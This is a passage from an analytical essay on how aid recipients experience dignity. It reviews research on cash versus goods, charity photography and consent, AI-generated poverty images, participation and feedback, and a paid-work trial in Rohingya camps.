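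The two experiments that measured feelings seem to disagree, since cash increased felt respect in Shapiro's trial and reduced positive feelings in Kibera. But Shapiro compared cash with farming programmes, while Kassirer and colleagues, working in Kibera, compared it with groceries. A training course may make a farmer feel that somebody thinks he doesn't know his job, while a bag of groceries is more like a present. Shapiro's recipients also got the money by phone instead of collecting it in person, and answered questions six months later. It seems plausible that some people feel uncomfortable accepting money but find spending it satisfying. If so, charities should make the handover as brief and private as possible, for example by sending the money by phone.

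People given unrestricted cash and people given the alternative differed much more in how they felt than in what they ended up with. In Congo, in Kalobeyei and in Shapiro's trial, both groups ate about equally well. A review cited by Kassirer and colleagues finds cash and food broadly comparable, with food doing better on calories and cash on some other measures. When the results are this close, an organisation can usually be guided by what recipients find respectful, as long as prices are stable and the shops have stock.

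The obvious way to do that is to let people choose, but none of these experiments randomly assigned a group to choose between cash and goods. A useful trial would offer some people cash, some people food, and the rest a choice of the two, then record who came and have outsiders ask how respected they felt. How the organisation asked people to choose would matter. A camp chairman in El-Miskin told Ground Truth Solutions that it would be wrong to tell someone who is trying to help you what kind of help you want. He might find it easier to tick a box on a form, and easier still to take cash without telling anyone what he planned to buy.

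## How do recipients want to be pictured and described?

Someone who receives cash by phone can keep the aid secret from her neighbours, but if she lets the charity photograph her, strangers may see her as poor for years afterwards.

### Why charities photograph recipients

Charities use photographs and films to raise money, to campaign and to draw attention to a crisis. Fundraisers generally believe that donors must feel a strong emotion, ideally sadness, before they give. Unpublished research by Save the Children in 2010 supported this belief. British audiences judged for themselves who was in need. One person said, "They're not starving enough," and a small sign that somebody was coping could stop people from donating.

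Critics have attacked pictures of starving children since the Ethiopian famine of the 1980s. They argue that showing a starving child alone makes a political and economic problem look like one person's misfortune and the child look like a passive victim waiting for foreigners to help. For decades, critics and defenders of these pictures argued largely without asking the people in them.

In *The People in the Pictures*, a study commissioned by Save the Children, Warrington and Crombie (2017) asked aid recipients how they want to be pictured and described. They held 39 interviews and 21 focus groups with 202 people in Britain, Jordan, Bangladesh and Niger between November 2014 and July 2015. Of these, 53 had appeared in the charity's films, posters or articles, 130 came from the same communities but had not appeared, and 19 were staff. The researchers showed people translated versions of the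 finished material and asked what they thought of it.

### Saying yes to the people who provide the aid

Almost everyone who appeared in the material remembered signing a consent form. But in Jordan, Bangladesh and Niger, most had only a vague idea of what the pictures were for. Zara, a mother in Niger whose critically ill son appeared in a film, said she had signed a paper but had too little education to understand it. Some women in Jordan had covered their faces for the camera, and later said they wouldn't have done so if they had known the purpose. The interviews took place months or years after the filming, so some people may have received a good explanation and forgotten it.

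The more serious problem is that the organisation asking for the picture also controls the aid, which a better consent form would not change. Many people in Bangladesh and Niger agreed because they hoped for help. Retna's neighbours in Bangladesh told her she would get money if she let the charity film her sick son. Nabiha, who had attended a Bangladeshi clinic for three years without missing a day, agreed when staff said they needed her picture. A group of teenage boys in Bangladesh looked at a news report about hungry families and concluded that the parents had given permission "due to the pangs of hunger".

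Nobody in the study described a threat to withdraw aid. Refusing might have had no consequences, but these people could not be sure of that, much as an employee can't be sure what will happen if she declines to appear in her company's advertising. For *I tell them to have Sumud, have Sabr, for your children*, Youssef, Anjum and Grzymała-Moszczyńska (2026) interviewed eight Syrian mothers in a camp on the Greek island of Lesvos. One, Sarah, said that Syrians were terrified of Europeans and did everything they could to make them happy. She wasn't talking about photographs, but someone who feels that way will find it hard to refuse one.

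Nicola, a British mother who had received a cooker from Save the Children, thought it only fair to help in return. Warrington and Crombie point out that acting on gratitude in this way can be empowering, because someone who has received help gets to give something. It can also reflect a sense of debt. The difference presumably depends on whether she could comfortably have said no. In Britain, staff rang people beforehand, told them they could stop at any time and left a number to call if they changed their minds. The people they asked also depended on the charity much less than a family in a refugee camp does.

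People sometimes refuse to be pictured. A staff member in Bangladesh remembered a woman who would not pose because the charity was collecting money that never reached her. To make refusing easier, Warrington and Crombie recommend leaving time between the request and the filming, and giving people a way to withdraw later. An organisation could go further by having someone with no influence over aid make the request and not tell aid staff who declined.

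Kenyans who ranked ten respectful practices put asking permission for photographs near the bottom, so consent may matter less to recipients than to the people who write ethical guidelines. But people can't easily judge how much permission matters if they don't know where a picture will go.

### Pride, shame and the price of showing suffering

Most of the people pictured were satisfied with the results. Parveen, a Bangladeshi mother, was proud that people around the world would learn about her and her daughter. A father in Britain was happy to show that dads can read to their children.

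Courtesy bias is a serious concern here because this was the charity's own study, and the charity had taken the pictures and might provide more help. One Bangladeshi woman said she had come to the research interview "with great hope". Outside Britain, people were also seeing the finished material for the first time, and many owned few or no photographs of their children, so a mother might be delighted to see her son on film without approving of the advertisement.

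Others were ashamed or afraid, for quite different reasons:

- Mustafa, a refugee in Jordan, did not want the charity to use pictures of his wife, because people might think the family was begging.
- Reem, another refugee there, disliked being filmed cooking with rubbish in her tent. She had also heard that the film would appear only on foreign channels, but people in Syria saw it, and her family worried that the regime might arrest her if she returned.
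- Several men in Bangladesh would not have let their children appear in a film about street children, because it would prove their failure as fathers.
- Mel, a British single mother, appeared on television news. Strangers online said she was too fat to be poor. The broadcast had left out that she was taking medication that made her gain weight.

People in Britain and Jordan worried about the consequences of being pictured far more than people in rural Bangladesh and Niger did. Warrington and Crombie suggest that this is partly because people in Britain and Jordan had more access to media and lived closer to the audience. If so, people in rural Niger may have worried less because they didn't know who would see the pictures. Reem's case shows how unreliable it is to promise that only people far away will see them.

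Aklima and Sanchita, who were photographed in rural Bangladesh, said the pictures couldn't be good because their lives weren't. They did not blame the photographer for how they looked. A more flattering photograph would do little for people in their position, whose shame came from having too little food and no money for their children's treatment.

Many people accepted pictures of suffering if they thought, as fundraisers argue, that the pictures would bring help. Women in Niger said that children with problems should be shown so that people who can help will. Men in Jordan worried that donors would forget refugees who seemed to be managing. "Happiness doesn't move people," said a group of teenagers in Zaatari, a large refugee camp in Jordan.

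Agreeing to show suffering because it raises money does not mean wanting to be known for it, and people in all four countries asked for more balance. Refugees in Jordan wanted to show the floods and water shortages, but also neighbours helping one another and the good lives they had led before the war. They liked a series of photographs of gardens in Zaatari. A mother in Niger suggested sending donors a picture of a child in distress and then one of a child smiling, to show them that their money had worked. David Girling, who researches charity communications, found a similar wish in a 2018 study in six African countries. The study called for pictures of people of all ages and different races, and for showing that people "have something to offer".

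People also objected to exaggeration. Wendy, a British mother, found the questions for her film much gloomier than the cheerful conversations beforehand. When the interviewer asked whether she would have survived without the charity's help, she replied, "Of course I would." The teenagers in Zaatari were suspicious of a fundraising poster that showed a girl alone by a tent in the snow. One teenager said they could put mud on their sister's face and take the same picture, but it wouldn't be the truth.

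The harshest criticism comes from Amar, one of eight women who spoke to Youssef and colleagues on Lesvos. She had volunteered with two NGOs for a long time and said they used refugees' pain to show how much they were helping. "They show us off like trophies to raise donations," she said. Displaced Colombians made the same complaint when they said their misery was paying for other people's hotels. Other women in Amar's group praised the kindness of NGO workers, and one said their smile was enough to put her at ease. But Amar had seen the organisations from the inside, and people who are kind to refugees in person can still use their pictures badly.

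### When someone local makes the appeal

Some recipients wanted to take their own pictures and tell their own stories. Save the Children had taught photography to some teenagers in Zaatari, and one said, "I want to take the photos, not be an object." In Niger, several people quoted a Hausa proverb that a song sounds sweeter from its author's mouth. A few men in Bangladesh disagreed because they thought people exaggerate their own problems and a narrator would be more believable.

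Charities have been reluctant to let recipients control how they are pictured and described because they fear losing donations. Crombie and Girling (2022), in *Who Owns the Story?*, tested whether this fear was justified with Amref Health Africa, a health charity. Kibera, in Nairobi, was a suitable place for the test because so many outsiders photograph it. One resident remembered feeling "like a tiger in a cage" at 16, when he was washing dishes after two days without food and a white woman took his picture and walked on.

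Four volunteer health workers from Kibera spent a week learning photography and designing appeals on subjects of their choice. The volunteers, researchers and staff then voted. The vote was tied, so the appeal that most of the volunteers preferred won. It was by Patrick Malachi, who had photographed elderly people who lived alone. In July 2021, Amref posted Malachi's leaflet to half of a group of existing supporters in Britain and its own leaflet, about Covid vaccines, to the other half.

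| | Malachi's leaflet | Amref's leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who received it | 898 | 896 |
| Gifts | 88 | 110 |
| Average gift | £76.23 | £55.50 |
| Total | £6,708 | £6,105 |

Malachi's leaflet raised £603 more than the charity's own, from fewer people, even though it never asked for a donation. A few unusually large gifts could explain the difference in totals, and the gap in the number of gifts could be chance, so the result doesn't prove "without doubt", as Crombie and Girling conclude, that such appeals can raise as much as a charity's own. The average gift was £76.23, up from £47.69 in earlier appeals, which is a rise of 60%, not the 38% Crombie and Girling report. The result is encouraging for charities that want to try this, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. It also doesn't show that donors responded to who told the story, because the leaflets had different subjects.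 Only seven donors, all over 55, answered the follow-up survey, and some said they sympathised because they were old themselves.

The experiment also complicates the idea that local control produces more dignified pictures. By the critics' usual standards, Amref's leaflet was more respectful than Malachi's. Amref's described health workers as heroes. Malachi's asked readers whether they had met an elderly person who was lonely, sick and without hope, and said his pictures reflected "sadness, fatigue and poverty".

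The poverty readers saw was also not Malachi's but that of elderly people such as Tom and Ake, who did not design the leaflet. But residents told the volunteers that they felt more comfortable with a photographer from their own community, and that outsiders asking for consent had intimidated them. That is a real improvement, though it came from the choice of photographer rather than from what the pictures showed. The volunteers were proud of the work, and Malachi was glad to have developed the story himself, "rather than the world telling my stories".

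### Three messages with the same money

A charity also portrays recipients in words, including the words it uses to their faces. The psychologist Catherine Thomas had noticed while working in Nairobi that some organisations described a poor neighbourhood as a strong and hopeful community, and others described it as a charity case. Thomas and colleagues tested the difference on 565 people in low-income settlements in the city. Everyone received cash worth two days' wages, with one of three messages chosen at random:

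- The poverty message said the money was for reducing poverty and meeting the basic needs of the poor.
- The individual message spoke of personal goals and financial independence.
- The community message spoke of people growing and supporting one another.

The messages did not restrict what people could buy, according to the experiment's registration, *More Than Money* (Abraham, 2020). Participants then answered questions that reinforced the message they had heard. Researchers measured how much stigma participants felt about receiving support and how confident they were in their ability to manage things. The researchers also offered them a choice of six videos, two on business skills and four for entertainment.

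The abstract in the AEA RCT Registry (2020) reports that both empowering messages raised people's confidence and their expectation of moving up in the world, compared with the poverty message. Only the community message significantly reduced stigma and led more people to choose business videos. Thomas, quoted in Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020), attributes this to the close ties in these settlements, where people do well only if those around them do too. Neither publication gives the size of the effects, so it is unclear whether changing the message would help recipients as much as a change such as shortening the queue.

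Recipients got the same amount of money and heard a randomly chosen message, so the wording must have caused the differences. It is less certain that these were differences in dignity. The researchers define dignity as a state in which recipients feel empowered and free of the stigma of aid, which is close to felt dignity but leaves out how staff treat them. The video choice is also an odd measure, since preferring a comedy is not a loss of dignity. People who had just heard a speech about building up the community may also have picked the business video because they thought the giver would approve.

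The reduction in stigma is the more relevant result. A message about neighbours supporting one another may have made the money feel more like sharing, as gifts of food seem to. This wording may have had an effect because it showed recipients what sort of people the giver thought they were. Putting people's names in a text message had no effect, perhaps because a name doesn't explain why they are getting help.

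When 1,400 would-be donors read or heard the same messages online, the wording made no difference to how much they said they would give. What they actually give might differ, and words about "the poor" may move people less than a photograph of a starving child, so the finding doesn't refute Save the Children's research on pictures. But it does suggest that charities gain little by telling recipients and donors that recipients are needy.

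A message that works in Nairobi could fail elsewhere, and running an experiment in every place would be slow. Thomas and colleagues found a cheaper method. They asked recipients to predict which message would best motivate people in their community to build skills. These predictions ranked the messages more accurately than small pilot experiments or participants' own ratings did. Charities could similarly ask a few dozen residents which photograph their neighbours would be proud of.

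### Pictures of people who do not exist

Image generators let charities show poverty without photographing anyone. *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* (Down, 2025) reports that generated pictures of extreme poverty, children and survivors of sexual violence are appearing in large numbers on stock photo sites. Critics use "poverty porn" for pictures that sensationalise poverty to arouse pity. Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher in Antwerp, has collected more than 100 such images from charity campaigns. He told The Guardian that organisations like them because they are cheap and "you don't need to bother with consent", according to Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*.

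Using pictures of invented people solves some problems. A regime cannot identify Reem from such a picture, children do not grow up with a permanent public record of having been malnourished, and nobody has to describe an assault to a film crew. Mothers do not have to guess whether refusing will affect their rations.

But viewers still draw conclusions about a group from the picture. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, argues that such images objectify the communities they represent even when no real person appears. Bond, Britain's network of international charities, warns in *Artificial authenticity* (2026) that generated images tend to fall back on children, poverty and crisis. Viewers who see a hundred invented African children, all starving and alone, will probably think of African children much as they would after seeing a hundred similar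 real photographs.

Something similar happened before AI, when Save the Children used actors in its television adverts about poverty in Britain. This spared real families the stigma, although its adverts about poverty abroad showed real children. One of the British adverts still made poor parents in general look bad, and British parents on low incomes objected to it. They thought the child on screen looked neglected, felt cross with the mother, and said that social workers would take such a child away.

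Fiction doesn't always have this effect. Refugees in Jordan also watched a Save the Children film in which a British actor played a child caught in a war. Several were moved, and teenage girls said the events it showed were real in Syria. They accepted an invented child because they recognised their own story, including the ordinary life before the war. They could presumably accept a generated picture too, but only if whoever wrote the prompt knew that story.

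Generated pictures also take away what some people liked about appearing in real ones. Parveen could not be proud of a picture of an invented mother. Mohamad, who took part in the photographs of gardens in Zaatari, could not use a picture of an invented gardener to show the world what Syrians had made there.

There is much more evidence on what the public thinks of AI-generated images than on what recipients think. In March 2026, the University of East Anglia published a study by Girling and Deborah Adesina of 171 such images from 17 organisations, along with more than 400 public comments. Nearly 70% of the images were meant to look like photographs, and poverty was the most common theme. Organisations labelled 85% of the images as AI-generated but were still criticised. Only 80 comments discussed the cause, while 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of using AI. Some commenters welcomed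 the technology as a way to protect vulnerable people. Comments come from people who feel strongly enough to write them, so they don't show how much money a charity would lose by using such images.

The study describes a conflict between donors who want an "authentic witness" and recipients who may want privacy. Researchers would have to ask recipients to learn how often the two conflict. They could show people in a camp four versions of the same appeal, one each with a real photograph, an actor, a generated image and a photograph that hides the person's face. They could ask which versions people would accept for themselves and which for their community. The answers might well differ, since someone may be relieved that a picture isn't of her and still resent how it portrays Syrians.

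The University of East Anglia and Bond recommend that charities let the people represented help write the prompts and approve the final images. This would give them some of the control that the teenagers in Zaatari wanted. But consent would again be a problem, because a woman whose food comes from the charity may find it as hard to reject its picture of a hungry refugee as to refuse to pose for one.

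## Does having a say make aid feel more respectful?

Letting recipients approve a charity's pictures would give them a say in how it portrays them. Many also want a say in the aid itself, including what it consists of, who gets it and when it comes. Aid organisations have promised them "participation" for years, but the word covers four quite different things:

- Information: the organisation tells people what will happen. A refugee in southern Chad told Ground Truth Solutions they had heard that the war in Ukraine was delaying their aid.
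- Consultation: the organisation asks people for their views but is free to ignore them. A woman in the Central African Republic said surveys asked what people ate and how they lived, but never what they really needed.
- Influence: what people say changes what happens. A volunteer group in Kyiv switched from cooking hot meals to supplying water filters when people asked for them.
- Control: recipients make the decision themselves. ALNAP's *Accountability & Participation*, a chapter of a 2018 study by a network that assesses humanitarian aid, describes organisations that give grants to community groups and let them take the lead.

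A complaint can fall under more than one of these, depending on what happens to it. Someone whose complaint gets a violent guard dismissed has had real influence, but a complaint that nobody reads achieves no more than an ignored survey.

An indigenous businessman in Ecuador summed up the usual arrangement by conjugating a verb: "I participate. You participate. They decide."

### The Listening Project

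*Time to Listen*, by Anderson, Brown and Jean, includes his remark among the results of the Listening Project. CDA Collaborative Learning Projects, an American non-profit, ran the project from late 2005 to 2009. Its teams talked with almost 6,000 people in 20 countries, from fishermen to government ministers.

The listeners were mostly staff of aid organisations. They went out in pairs, usually unannounced, and asked people in tea shops, fields and homes whether they would talk. One held the conversation while the other took notes. They asked broad questions about people's experience of aid, what had worked and what should change, and did not use a questionnaire. To reduce courtesy bias, the project mixed staff from different organisations and tried to send them to places where they did not normally work.

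People in every country said that aid was a good thing and that they were grateful for it, but few wanted more. They complained about waste, haste, and decisions that outsiders had made before meeting them.

Anderson and her co-authors trace these complaints to how aid organisations are funded. An organisation usually has to write a proposal before it can send staff anywhere, and the proposal must specify who will receive what and with what results. So by the time staff call a village meeting, the organisation has already made the main decisions, and staff can ask little more than whether people want what it is offering. Villagers may say yes out of politeness. Staff then have to spend the money on schedule and report how much they delivered, which leaves little time for conversation and little reason to change the plan.

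The book calls this a "delivery system" and argues that it turns recipients into "objects" of other people's planning. Unlike a shop that ignores its customers, an aid organisation can ignore recipients for years and stay open as long as its donors are satisfied. This would explain how well-meaning staff can treat people disrespectfully. Many aid workers told the project that they wanted to spend more time with people but had reports due.

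A reviewer on Oxfam's blog found much of this highly convincing, but objected to "the crassness of its generalizations" and considered its account of the delivery system something of a caricature. The reviewer wanted the book to distinguish emergency relief from long-term development, and charities from government donors. That is a fair objection. A family that needs a tent tonight has less use for a long discussion of priorities than a village planning a school.

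Anderson and colleagues also write "many people" far more often than they give a number. They treat the similarity of the complaints across countries as strong evidence. But facilitators from the same organisation prepared the listeners and helped analyse the notes everywhere, which could have made the reports more alike than the conversations were. People in several Ethiopian herding communities did have a say, helping to choose who would get training and later seeing some of their suggestions in the projects. The book is therefore better evidence of how recipients come to be left out than of how often it happens.

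### How much more respected do consulted people feel?

In 2018, ALNAP asked about 5,000 aid recipients whether aid workers had treated them with dignity and respect. It reports that people who could give feedback were 3.5 times more likely to say yes than those who could not, and that people whom organisations had consulted were 3.1 times more likely to say yes than those who had not been consulted. The 2022 edition of the survey, with over 4,000 recipients, gives lower figures of 2.9 times for feedback and 2.4 times for consultation.

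These ratios make the difference sound larger than it was. According to ALNAP's *Crisis-affected populations, accountability and dignity* (2022), 73% of all recipients said aid workers treated them with dignity, and only one in three said they could give feedback. Even if everyone in that third felt treated with dignity, and they were literally 2.9 times as likely to feel this way as everyone else, the figure for everyone else would be 34%. The overall figure would then be at most 56%, not the reported 73%.

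The 2.9 is therefore probably a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of people who say yes for each person who says no. If so, roughly 85% of those who could give feedback felt they were treated with dignity, compared with 67% of the rest. That is still a considerable gap, but most people who couldn't give feedback also felt well treated.

The gap doesn't show that feedback makes people feel respected. A well-run organisation may ask for opinions and also have polite staff and short queues. People who already feel respected may be more willing to speak up and more likely to remember being asked. Courtesy bias may also lead people to say both that they were asked and that they felt respected.

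Another ALNAP result suggests a similar explanation. In 2022, people whom organisations had consulted were also 2.5 times more likely to say that they had received enough aid. Asking people what they need may improve the choice of goods, but it doesn't increase the amount. It seems more likely that consultation is more common in generous programmes, or that contented people answer every question favourably.

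ALNAP itself warned in 2018 that the figures did not establish cause, and pointed to Iraq, where recipients gave one of the highest scores for dignity (76%) but the lowest for consultation (37%) and feedback (15%). Some people interviewed elsewhere had not been asked for their views and did not much mind. People in Haiti resented having no part in decisions more than people in Yemen did. In a crisis, people may have more urgent things to do than attend meetings, and some, like the camp chairman in El-Miskin, may find it rude to make demands.

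### Asking people and then ignoring them

In the 2022 survey, people who said they had only partial opportunities to give feedback rated their treatment lower than people who had none. ALNAP suggests that poor consultation may be worse than none because it raises expectations and then disappoints them.

The survey cannot confirm this. Someone who answers "partially" to one question may be reluctant to give a full yes to the next. People also have the most reason to complain when staff have treated them badly, so the bad treatment may have come before the complaint.

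But interviews show how consultation could do harm. One person in a camp in Bangladesh said residents had complained about a blocked drain at least 300 times in three years and had heard nothing. After so many complaints, residents can no longer suppose that the organisation doesn't know about the drain, and are left to conclude that it doesn't care. Refugees in Lebanon renamed a UN hotline the "coldline". In Chad's Lac province, a man told Ground Truth Solutions that people despised organisations that came to collect information and never returned.

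Being asked about their need for aid can also be degrading for people. In Yemen and Lebanon, ALNAP heard of people who were too ashamed to answer such questions and received no aid as a result.

Ground Truth Solutions' 2022 analysis of ten crises suggests that recipients distinguish being consulted from having influence. Most people who felt consulted did not think their opinion changed anything. Feeling consulted correlated strongly with feeling able to influence aid only in Burkina Faso. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, 94% of respondents thought it important that people in their community could influence aid, but only 36% thought they could.

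A woman in Les Cayes, Haiti, said, "The only right we have is to receive", because recipients knew nothing about what the people in charge were doing. Another woman there insisted on the right to ask questions, "because we are all people, with the same rights", though neither woman was asking to run the aid programme.

People do not seem to need to get their way to feel respected. In 2025, Ground Truth Solutions and the charity Concern Worldwide held 22 group discussions and 24 interviews in four provinces of Chad. People there knew that money was short and did not expect immediate solutions, but they wanted to hear what organisations were trying to do and what was preventing them. Refugees who could not get their own shelters suggested building large shared ones for 50 people each or having families live together temporarily. Anderson and colleagues similarly conclude that people who feel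 heard can accept outcomes they did not suggest.

Some participants in Chad travelled for up to three days to attend the final session. That is good evidence that they wanted to be heard, but not that the discussions made aid feel more respectful. Concern already worked in the villages, so people may also have come hoping for more aid. Ground Truth Solutions warns that discussions without a plan of action cause frustration and mistrust.

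These discussions now often have to be about what to cut. *Humanitarni sistem pred jednim od najvećih slomova od Drugog svjetskog rata* (2026), an article by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna on ALNAP's latest edition, reports that humanitarian funding fell from $47.5 billion in 2022 to about $33.3 billion in 2025. Aid reached 64 million fewer people in 2025 than in 2024. Ground Truth Solutions' *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset* (2025) draws on more than 34,000 conversations in 12 countries and argues that the priorities of people in crises should guide these decisions. Its first recommendation is to support the help that communities already organise for themselves. But if an organisation has already decided which clinic to close, asking people about it will probably only add to their resentment.

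### Complaining about the people who provide the aid

Even an organisation that answers complaints may not receive many. A refugee in Chad told Ground Truth Solutions that people did not report abuses "for fear of being taken off the list". In Syria, 92% of people who were asked for a favour in exchange for aid did not report it. The most common reasons were distrust of the complaints system (76%) and fear of losing aid (59%).

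The fear of complaining is sometimes justified. ALNAP heard that governments in Yemen had excluded people from distributions because they complained. An aid worker in Venezuela described getting letters full of thanks, hugs and blessings instead of complaints. The worker could see that there must be problems but could not learn from the letters what they were.

A better hotline would not remove this fear, because the person complaining still depends on the organisation that runs it. Complaining as a group may help, because it is harder to remove a whole neighbourhood from an aid list than one woman. Some people in Somalia also thought that organisations responded better to groups than to individuals.

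### What Kenyans thought would help

Support for collective protest did surprisingly well when researchers asked people to choose among respectful practices. Wein, Perrin and Munthali (2024), in *Affirming Dignity in International Development*, gave 70 researchers and aid practitioners a list of 64 ideas and asked each to pick the ten that would do the most to make people feel that others respected their dignity. They then showed ten of the most popular ideas to 251 Kenyans, who could pick up to five.

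| Practice | Kenyans who picked it |
|---|---|
| Meetings in person to explain a programme's progress | 61% |
| Support for community groups to speak up or protest | 53% |
| Telling the community how well the programme worked | 49% |
| Formal consent from each participant at the start | 45% |
| Respect for recipients as part of staff appraisals | 44% |
| Asking people what kinds of aid they want | 43% |
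| Workshops to help design the programme | 43% |
| Fair pay for both local and foreign staff | 41% |
| Permission for photographs and videos | 36% |
| Workshops to agree on how to measure success | 27% |

The experts' favourite was the design workshop, which 41 of the 70 picked. It came seventh among the Kenyans. Recipients at a workshop give up their time, and the organisation still decides. The Kenyans' first choice was a meeting where somebody explains what is going on. This gives people information rather than power, although they can ask questions and see who is answering. Kenyan women's second choice was also information, in this case about how well the programme had worked. Protest is at the other extreme from information, because it puts pressure on an organisation that won't listen.

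The ranking is only a rough guide, because people were predicting what would help and nobody tried the practices out. The Kenyans belonged to an online survey panel, most were under 30, and only 23% had personally received help from a charity. The rest were imagining how a disadvantaged group would feel. It is reassuring that those who had received help chose the same top two practices, but there were only 59 or so of them.

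The results also depend on which ten ideas the Kenyans saw. Apologies for mistakes and compensation for failures each got 21 votes from the experts, as many as support for protest, but were not among the ten. Two ideas with 22 votes, a choice of when aid arrives and payment for time spent on a programme, were also missing. None of the ten let recipients make the final decision, so the study doesn't show whether people would value that more than a good meeting.

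### When recipients decide

CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from more than 200 aid organisations, treats accountability as fundamentally a question of power and who shapes decisions. By that standard, little has changed. In ALNAP's 2018 survey of 1,170 aid practitioners, only 21% rated recipients' influence or control over decisions as good, the lowest result in the survey. Staff described the community grants as "pilots" or "islands" that were unlikely to change the system.

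The Listening Project found people who had shared control of aid projects and were proud of it. In parts of Kosovo, residents chose projects with the municipality and a charity, helped select contractors, and contributed money or labour. One resident said, "Our participation was very valuable—we wanted to own it."

Anderson and colleagues suggest changing how donors pay for aid so that this could happen more often. Donors would fund visits to listen to people before anyone wrote a proposal. The organisation and a group that local people trusted would then write the proposal together, with an upper limit on spending. They could draw the money from an account when they needed it, instead of having to spend it by a deadline.

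Pride like that in Kosovo could come from making the decision, from getting a better project, or from the attention. A trial could separate these explanations by giving every village the same budget and staff and randomly assigning villages to three groups. In the first group, staff would explain the plan. In the second, they would ask for opinions and report back on what they did with them. In the third, residents would hold a binding vote. Outside interviewers would then ask everyone how respected they felt. The most informative villages would be those that voted for what the organisation had already planned, because any difference there could not come from a better project.

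Such a trial would also have to ask people who had no real part in the decision, because a community that controls the money can humiliate its own members. The leader of a women's association in Mali described how this happens. Donors only fund associations, so a woman founds one, makes her sisters secretary and treasurer, and recruits a hundred members who have no right to question anything. The money goes to the president, and anyone who keeps asking about it is pushed aside. When the donors return, the leaders pay some members to attend a meeting, and the donors leave satisfied.

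People in Chad proposed joint committees of refugees, other displaced people and local residents, and some wanted quotas for women and young people. Such committees might prevent the worst abuses, but they would still have to turn some people down, and a refusal from a neighbour could hurt more than one from a stranger. Cash paid to each household lets people choose what to buy without a committee's permission, but it gives them no say in how much money they get, who else gets it or when it stops. In Nigeria, 95% of cash recipients told Ground Truth Solutions that they felt informed about the aid available to them, but only 34% knew when their payments would end.

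## Can respectful treatment remove the indignity of depending on aid?

Many Rohingya refugees told interviewers that they had felt both most dignified and least dignified when they crossed the border into Bangladesh and local people and charities took them in. Mosel and Holloway report that the refugees felt dignified because somebody had recognised their struggle and was helping, but undignified because they realised they could no longer take care of their own families. The second feeling did not depend on anyone being rude to them, so more respectful treatment probably would not remove it.

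### Two judgements about one moment

A 55-year-old woman who arrived at the Balukhali camp in October 2017 described her family as "homeless and barely human" on their first day. But she told researchers that she felt most dignified then because of the warmth of the Bangladeshis, according to Humanitarian Practice Network.

The two feelings are compatible because they are about different things. Someone whose house has burned down can be moved when neighbours take in their children, and also ashamed that they can't house the children themselves. The neighbours' kindness can strongly affect the first feeling, but the shame will probably last until the family has a home again.

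Some of the interviewers were Bangladeshi, so people may have exaggerated their praise for the welcome out of courtesy. But courtesy can't explain why they also called the same moment their least dignified.

The Rohingya still depended on aid after the brief welcome ended. Many said that humanitarian agencies decided what they could eat and wear, and where they could sleep.

### What people lose besides income

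One Rohingya man called earning a living "a big part of Rohingya identity and our idea of dignity". Women said similar things. One, aged 35, wanted a chance to work so that her people could help themselves.

Syrians in Lebanon also could not use their skills. Some had been lawyers, engineers, teachers or doctors, but Lebanon does not let them practise. A man in Tripoli said he put work above everything else to protect his dignity. South Sudanese refugees in Uganda missed having land to farm. The government had not given them any, so people who were proud of hard work had to rely on others for food.

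Displaced Colombian men saw food aid as a sign that they had failed to provide, and they thought of a dignified home as land they owned. Women thought of it as safety for themselves and their families. A secure shelter built by an aid organisation might therefore meet most of a woman's idea of living with dignity but little of her husband's.

### A trial of paid work against equal cash

If losing work is a harm of its own, people should benefit more from earning money than from simply receiving it. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested this with 745 Rohingya aged 18 to 45 in three Bangladeshi camps. They randomly assigned small areas of the camps, with five participants in each, to one of three groups for eight weeks:

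| Group | People | Task | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 165 | A five-minute survey each week | 50 taka ($0.60) |
| Cash | 165 | The same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) |
| Work | 415 | The survey, plus about three days' work | About 450 taka |

People in the work group walked around their part of the camp four times each working day and recorded what 15 neighbours were doing. They ticked pictures of activities such as napping or sitting at a tea stall, so they didn't need to read. The job took about two and a half hours a day.

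The main outcome was an index of seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth. Relative to the comparison group, work raised the index by 0.21 units and cash raised it by 0.06, though the cash effect could be due to chance. The paper describes the effect of work as four times that of cash, but the estimate for cash is too imprecise to support an exact ratio. It is much more certain that work raised the index more than cash did.

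At the start of the trial, 78% of participants scored as depressed on a standard questionnaire. By the end, workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the comparison group. Their symptoms had eased by nearly as much as the initial gap in symptoms between people who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not.

This happened even though the cash group avoided many of the humiliations of ordinary aid. Researchers assigned people to groups by a random number that participants could see on a tablet, and paid them in relative privacy in a neighbour's home. The money was enough to at least double what a person could consume in a week. It made people more satisfied with their lives but did little for the rest of the index.

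For the measure closest to felt dignity, participants imagined the person who brought the greatest value to their family, gave that person a 10, and then ranked themselves. Workers ranked themselves higher than the comparison group did. The cash group ranked itself slightly lower, although this too could be chance. Women's rankings rose with either work or cash, while men's rose with work and fell with cash. The researchers had described the cash as payment for answering surveys, partly to prevent this. The separate results for men and women are only suggestive, though they are more believable because they resemble what Colombian men and women said about food aid.

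After the eight weeks, the researchers offered workers one more week at various wages. About 70% were willing to work for nothing (the abstract gives 66%). Of all the workers, 55% preferred working unpaid to receiving 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had saved, for a short survey. Courtesy doesn't easily explain this choice, since the same organisation offered both options.

The experience of working seems to have mattered, because people's wellbeing was lower the longer it had been since their last working day. Hope of a future job seems a less likely explanation. A random half of participants received a certificate to show to employers, and it made no difference to their wellbeing. Workers also did not expect to find more work afterwards than the cash group did.

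The trial can't show that everyone in the camps would rather work, because it included only people willing to work for two months. The job was also unusually pleasant, with light duties and no risk of dismissal or a severe reprimand, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other kinds of work.

### Jobs that humiliate

Aid organisations can easily underpay people who are willing to work for nothing. In Kakuma, a camp in north-western Kenya, they employ refugees as teachers, interpreters and health workers, and pay them a small "incentive" instead of a salary because the law restricts formal employment. In *Livelihoods and Prosperity* (Mohamed, 2024), a study with 41 participants by a Somali refugee who lives in the camp, a teacher said refugees earned at most 9,000 shillings a month (about $70), while Kenyans earned 50,000 or more for the same workload.

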